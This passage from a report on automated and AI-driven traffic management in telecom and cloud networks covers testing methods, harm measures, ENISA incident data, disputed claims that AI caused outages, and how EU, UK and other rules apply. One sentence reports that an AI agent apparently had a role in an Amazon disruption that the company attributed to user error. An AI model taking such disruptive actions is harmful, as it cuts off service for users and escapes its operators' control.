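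Recordings made behind an existing filter also omit the traffic it blocked. If the old filter wrongly blocked a company's mobile app, a new filter with the same fault will seem harmless when tested on the recording. Recording in front of the filter solves this. Operators should also keep recordings of traffic surges during storms, elections and product launches, because a typical week contains few of them.

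In adversarial testing, specialists try to get hostile traffic past the filter or trick it into blocking innocent users. Success rates in the earlier studies ranged from about a third to over 96%, depending heavily on what the testers knew and what they were allowed to change. A useful test report therefore states what access the testers had, how many attempts they made and whether they sent real packets. If 200 attempts all fail, the success rate of such attempts is probably below about 1.5%, but a real attacker will look for something the testers didn't try.

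Fault injection means breaking parts of the system on purpose. Engineers might delay the telemetry by five minutes, give the filter an oversized file, set every score to zero or cut the controller off from its routers. They can then see whether the system fails open, closed or stale as its designers intended. This is the most direct test of the faults behind Cloudflare's November 2025 outage.

Its weakness is scale, because an operator that experiments on its live network normally limits the experiment to a small share of its equipment, which leaves the rest with plenty of spare capacity. Switching off 1% of servers that run at 80% of capacity raises the load on the others only to 80.8%, which would not trigger the cascade that follows the loss of 14%. A full-scale copy of the network could reveal that cascade, but it would be very expensive and would need the right hardware, which Microsoft's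 load tests before the Exchange outage mostly lacked.

### Drills and reviews

Live drills test people as well as equipment. On 25 June 2023, a configuration error disrupted the system BT uses to answer the UK's 999 calls, and nearly 14,000 call attempts failed. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that BT's first attempt to switch to its backup platform had failed because the instructions were poorly documented and the team didn't know the process. It fined BT £17.5 million in 2024. The case involved a conventional fault and human error. Practising the switch would probably have exposed the poor instructions and the team's unfamiliarity with the process, both of which prolonged the disruption.

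Drills can still miss serious gaps, as they did at Rogers. They tend to take place during working hours, when everyone is present and knows the fault is artificial. An operator can make a drill harder by starting it at 3 a.m. and not telling the responding team what has broken.

Post-incident review is the only one of these methods based on a real failure on the full network. In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, published its review of an outage at AT&T that February. AT&T had put a misconfigured piece of equipment into service at night. Within minutes, the network automatically entered a "protect mode" and disconnected every device. Staff reversed the change in about two hours, but so many phones then tried to register that full recovery took at least 12 hours. More than 92 million calls failed, including over 25,000 to 911. The FCC criticised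 AT&T for inadequate testing and a lack of peer review. The automation involved was conventional, not AI. If the review had recorded only "configuration error", it would have left out the automatic disconnection that turned a local mistake into a national outage.

Reviews miss harm that nobody noticed, such as a short wrongful block. They also depend on records that the parties may dispute. After US authorities stopped flights nationwide on 13 November 2026, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress that the cause was "a bad installation" of a router, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The transportation secretary accused L3Harris of withholding network logs and asked for an independent investigation. L3Harris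 denied withholding them. To rerun a decision made by software, reviewers also need the version of the model, its inputs at the time and the score it produced.

### Measures of harm

To compare filters, or the same filter before and after a change, an operator needs measures that it defines in advance.

**Legitimate traffic lost** is the share of legitimate requests or calls that the defence drops. If the defence drops *D* of them and lets *P* through, the share is *D*/(*D* + *P*). The operator has to estimate *D*, for example with test transactions or the random sampling described earlier. The operator should also count the users affected, because a 1% loss may mean that everyone occasionally has to reload a page or that one user in a hundred has no service. It should also report how much attack traffic got through, because a filter that drops nothing loses no legitimate traffic.

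**User-hours lost** works like the user-minutes in the blast-radius formula, but adds up the losses of groups whose service returned at different times: Σ *u*ᵢ*t*ᵢ, where the *u*ᵢ users in group *i* lose service for *t*ᵢ hours. If a million people lose service, half for two hours and half for ten, the loss is 6 million user-hours. Multiplying the peak number of users by the full length of the outage would give 10 million.

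**Time to detect** is the time from the first harm until an alarm signals it or a person notices it, and **time to restore** is the time from the first harm until service returns. Both measures depend on when the harm began, and accounts of the Exchange outage disagree on that by more than an hour. As with attack durations, the mean and the median can differ widely, and an operator that publishes only the median doesn't show how long its worst outage lasted.

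### What the incident record contains

European telecom operators must report major incidents to national authorities, which pass summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The latest breakdown of these incidents, *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), counts 188 incidents and 1,743 million lost user-hours. The last column of the table is calculated by dividing the report's figures.

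| Cause | Incidents | Share | User-hours lost (millions) | Per incident (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 | 4.8 |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 | 11.5 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 | 24.2 |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 | 12.3 |

The more detailed causes are more relevant to automation. Faulty software changes and updates, which fall partly under system failures and partly under human errors, caused 29 incidents. Naydenov and colleagues put the user-hours lost to these incidents at 515 million in one place and 524 million in another. The second figure matches the sum of the system-failure and human-error parts and is about 30% of all user-hours lost.

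Of the 1,930 major telecom incidents recorded between 2012 and 2024, only 114 were malicious, and 48% of those were denial-of-service attacks. Such attacks therefore caused fewer than 3% of all the incidents. For a telecom network as a whole, a bad update looks like a greater danger than a flood of traffic, which is a reason not to rush new defences into service. However, these figures understate the danger of attacks, because they leave out attacks that a filter stopped and floods that took down a single customer's website without causing a telecom outage.

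User-hours lost fell by more than half from 3,906 million in 2023. Hours lost to faulty software changes fell by 2,207 million, slightly more than the total did. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks may be becoming more resilient, but it is at least as likely that a few enormous software failures inflated the 2023 figure. One quieter year is not enough to establish a trend.

Newer figures from the ENISA database cover all sectors together. As of June 2026, reports of malicious actions had risen from 466 in 2024 to 941 in 2025, while reports of system failures had fallen from 753 to 447. Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's national computer emergency team, concludes that these numbers are not fit for decision making. The team's *Incident Reporting* (2026) explains that the data combine reports made under several laws, that countries introduced the newest rules at different times, and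 that in Austria voluntary reports include a much higher share of malicious incidents than mandatory ones. The rise in reports of malicious actions may therefore reflect a change in who reports rather than a doubling of attacks.

Rob Karas of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said on 18 November 2026 that outages in the previous week were "up a little bit", but not significantly, compared with the 52 weeks before it (MeriTalk, 2026). He was speaking at a conference, referred to outages across the internet and did not present published data. A count also gives a small outage the same weight as Microsoft's. His team's comparison is still better evidence than that month's headlines, which gave many people in the United States the impression that outages were multiplying. João Tomé (2026), who analyses internet data at IPinfo, also finds that such clusters of failures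 are not new. Amazon's cloud, Azure and Cloudflare all had major outages within a month in late 2025.

### Why reports rarely reveal an AI cause

The ENISA database sorts incidents into seven root-cause categories: system failure, malicious action, human error, third-party failure, external event, other and unknown. None is specific to AI, and the table shows which categories some failures involving AI would probably fall under.

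| What happened | Probable category |
|---|---|
| A learned filter blocks real callers | System failure (software bug) |
| A new model goes live and misjudges traffic | System failure or human error (faulty software change) |
| An engineer approves a harmful command proposed by an agent | Human error |
| A supplier's model makes the mistake | Third-party failure |
| An attacker fools a classifier | Malicious action |

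Each label would be accurate, but a regulator could not learn from any of them that a model had made the decision. About a quarter of the reports for 2025 list the cause as unknown.

Many wrongful blocks are too short or too small to require a report. Under the FCC's rules, an operator generally has to report a phone outage only if it lasts at least 30 minutes and totals at least 900,000 user-minutes. The filter in the earlier base-rate example blocked 49,950 legitimate addresses. If each belonged to one phone subscriber and the block lasted ten minutes, the outage would total 499,500 user-minutes and fall below both thresholds. If the same mistake happened every day for a year, it would total about 182 million user-minutes, and the operator would not have to report any of it.

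Companies also have some freedom in how they describe a cause. Amazon attributed the December 2025 disruption to user error, and the public learned of the AI agent's reported role from a newspaper's sources, not from an incident report. The absence of AI from the statistics is therefore weak evidence that AI causes few outages. Regulators could get better evidence by asking on their forms which system chose the harmful action, whether it had learned from data, and whether a person approved the action first.

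### Claims that AI caused recent outages

Poor records also make it easy to blame AI without evidence. On 14 January 2026, Verizon's mobile network failed for at least ten hours, and many phones could make only emergency calls or no calls at all. ABC Money (2026) later claimed that a single line of AI-generated code had caused the outage and that Verizon had acknowledged this, but the article cites no document, spokesperson or other source.

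Verizon's known statements don't support the claim. The company blamed "a software issue" the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Verizon Issues $20 Credits to Customers Affected by Outage* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that Verizon had posted no explanation of the cause on its website. On 20 January, the company repeated that it was a software issue and said that a full review was under way and that nothing indicated a cybersecurity problem, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’* (2026). The FCC notice that opened a public inquiry, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information on Effects* (2026), doesn't name a cause either.

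None of these statements mentions AI, so the claim is unsupported. It could still be true, because "a software issue" could include AI-generated code. Verizon could settle the question by publishing its review.

The outages of November 2026 prompted similar suspicions, this time met with explicit denials. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft called the Exchange outage unrelated to AI agents and that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the grounding of flights. Bedford spoke a day after the event, before investigators had found the faulty equipment, so his statement was weak evidence at first. His more detailed account to Congress in December, about a technician, a damaged fibre line and a router, is consistent with it. Even so, one stranded traveller quoted in CityNews' *Could everything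 be broken?* (2026) said she didn't necessarily believe what the government said. Independent reviews would address such doubts better than further denials.

AI may have contributed indirectly to some other outages that month by making software fixes so urgent that people installed faulty ones. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, cites specialists who say that AI models are finding software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them. João Tomé likewise attributes some of the failures to hurried patching and notes that the US National Security Agency's network went down after an update. Network operators could plausibly face the same risk, but it differs from the risk of a model blocking the wrong traffic, and better filters would not reduce it.

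### Traffic management under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for permitted uses to high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55, one of the introductory notes that courts use to interpret the Act, takes its list of such infrastructure from another EU directive. The list includes public telecom networks, internet exchange points, DNS providers, cloud services and content delivery networks. Most of the companies in this report therefore work in a covered sector, but it is unclear whether their software is a safety component.

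The Act defines a safety component broadly, as one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55 more narrowly describes components that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Under the recital, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

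| System | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DDoS filter | Not high-risk | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Controller that balances load between links | Probably not high-risk | It serves performance, and the network may need it to function |
| rApp that switches off cells to save energy | Unclear | It has no safety function, but its failure could cut off emergency calls |
| AI that protects capacity for emergency calls | Probably high-risk | It directly protects people's safety |
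| One product that filters attacks and balances load | Unclear | Cybersecurity is no longer its only purpose |

These are readings of the text, not rulings, and the Act gives no telecom example that would settle the unclear cases.

The cybersecurity exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since defenders have to update their tools quickly and other EU rules already cover network security. But a blocked emergency call does the same harm whether the model that blocked it was meant for security or for saving energy. The filter in the hazard table could block emergency calls across a region, yet it would probably fall outside the high-risk rules because its maker built it only to stop attacks.

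Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Oversight has to match the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy, but a person does not have to approve every action. A controller that acts within seconds could therefore comply through supervision and a stop control. In a network, stopping safely is the hard part, because the controller's last routes or rules can stay in place after it stops.

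Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. Because of the base-rate problem, an operator should also ask for a traffic classifier's precision at a realistic base rate. The system must also withstand faults, if necessary with backups or fail-safe plans, and resist attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model. If the system keeps learning in operation, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions, as when a filter learns from its own blocks.

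A company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Those logs would contain much of the information needed for a post-incident review.

These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses. Systems in service by the start date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. An operator could therefore run an older model for years without meeting Articles 14 and 15, though this would be harder if it redesigned the model often.

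The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports could finally provide an official record of AI as a cause of such disruption. However, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law only have to report violations of fundamental rights. A telecom operator that builds its own system may well fall into this group.

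### NIS2

The main EU law on network security is the NIS2 directive, which replaced the earlier telecom reporting rules in October 2024. It makes no distinction between AI and other software. Operators must manage risks to their systems from every source, including accidents. The required measures cover incident handling, backups, crisis management, suppliers and secure development. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable for failures.

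After a significant incident, an operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must give the likely root cause. If that was a faulty model, a thorough operator would say so, but an operator that wrote only "software fault" would also comply.

A separate EU regulation sets more detailed technical requirements for cloud services, content delivery networks and DNS providers, but not for ordinary telecom operators. The companies it covers must have a formal procedure for changing their systems, and if an emergency forces them to bypass it, they must document the result and explain why they did so. This rule fits the manual cleanup at Azure Front Door in October 2025, where it would have produced a record of the bypass but would not have prevented the crash.

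### The United Kingdom

UK telecom law's definition of a security compromise includes anything that reduces a network's availability, performance or functionality. A filter that blocks real customers could therefore count even if no attacker is involved. Providers must identify, reduce and prepare for such risks, and tell Ofcom about compromises that have a significant effect.

The government's telecoms security code of practice, first issued in 2022, explains how larger providers can comply with the regulations behind it. It focuses particularly on "network oversight functions", the systems that supervise and control the most security-critical parts of a network. A controller that can install filters on every router would probably qualify, so its operator should protect it from intruders more strictly than ordinary equipment. The regulations also restrict where providers may keep tools that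 monitor traffic in real time, and nobody should be able to reach these tools from a short list of countries that includes China and Russia. These rules protect the controller from outsiders but do little to make its decisions correct.

In its 2024 resilience guidance, Ofcom expects providers to avoid single points of failure and to build automatic failover into important sites, so that traffic moves immediately when equipment breaks. The Exchange outage showed that automatic failover is dangerous when the site receiving the traffic lacks spare capacity. The guidance isn't itself binding, but Ofcom can consider it when judging whether a provider has met its legal duties.

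### The United States, Canada and Australia

US rules focus on reporting. For most phone outages above the threshold, an operator must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering the outage, file an initial report within three days and send a final report, with the root cause, within 30 days. The FCC normally keeps these reports confidential, so researchers can't search them for failures of automation. The rules don't regulate the logic software uses to block or reroute traffic. The public inquiry into the Verizon outage focused mainly on its effects, such as whether people could reach 911, and on Verizon's handling of it.

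Canada tightened its rules after the Rogers outage. In 2022, the large operators agreed to let each other's customers roam in an emergency, to assist each other and to keep the public informed. An interim order in 2023 required them to tell the regulator about a major outage within two hours and to file a detailed report within 14 days. In the letter *Assessment of Rogers’ measures to improve reliability*, the regulator's secretary general (Morin, 2024) accepted that Rogers had addressed the cause of its outage, but required it to report by July 2025 on whether the measures still worked and on its progress in separating the mobile and fixed-line cores. The check on whether the measures still worked matters for automation because one of them was the new and still unproven risk-rating algorithm.

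Australia's reforms after the Optus outage come closest to regulating a particular automated action. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of the Bean review, and new rules require operators to inform customers quickly during major outages. Changes to the emergency-call rules in 2025 address the base stations that held on to phones after losing the core network. A station that loses its core connection should now stop transmitting, so that phones can find a competitor's network. Engineers can test this by disconnecting a station from its core and checking that it stops transmitting. The rule applies whether the station uses a fixed timer or a learned model.

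Thailand, by contrast, has written guidelines specifically for AI in telecom services. According to TelecomTV, its regulator's framework is risk-based but not legally binding, so operators can decide how much of it to follow.
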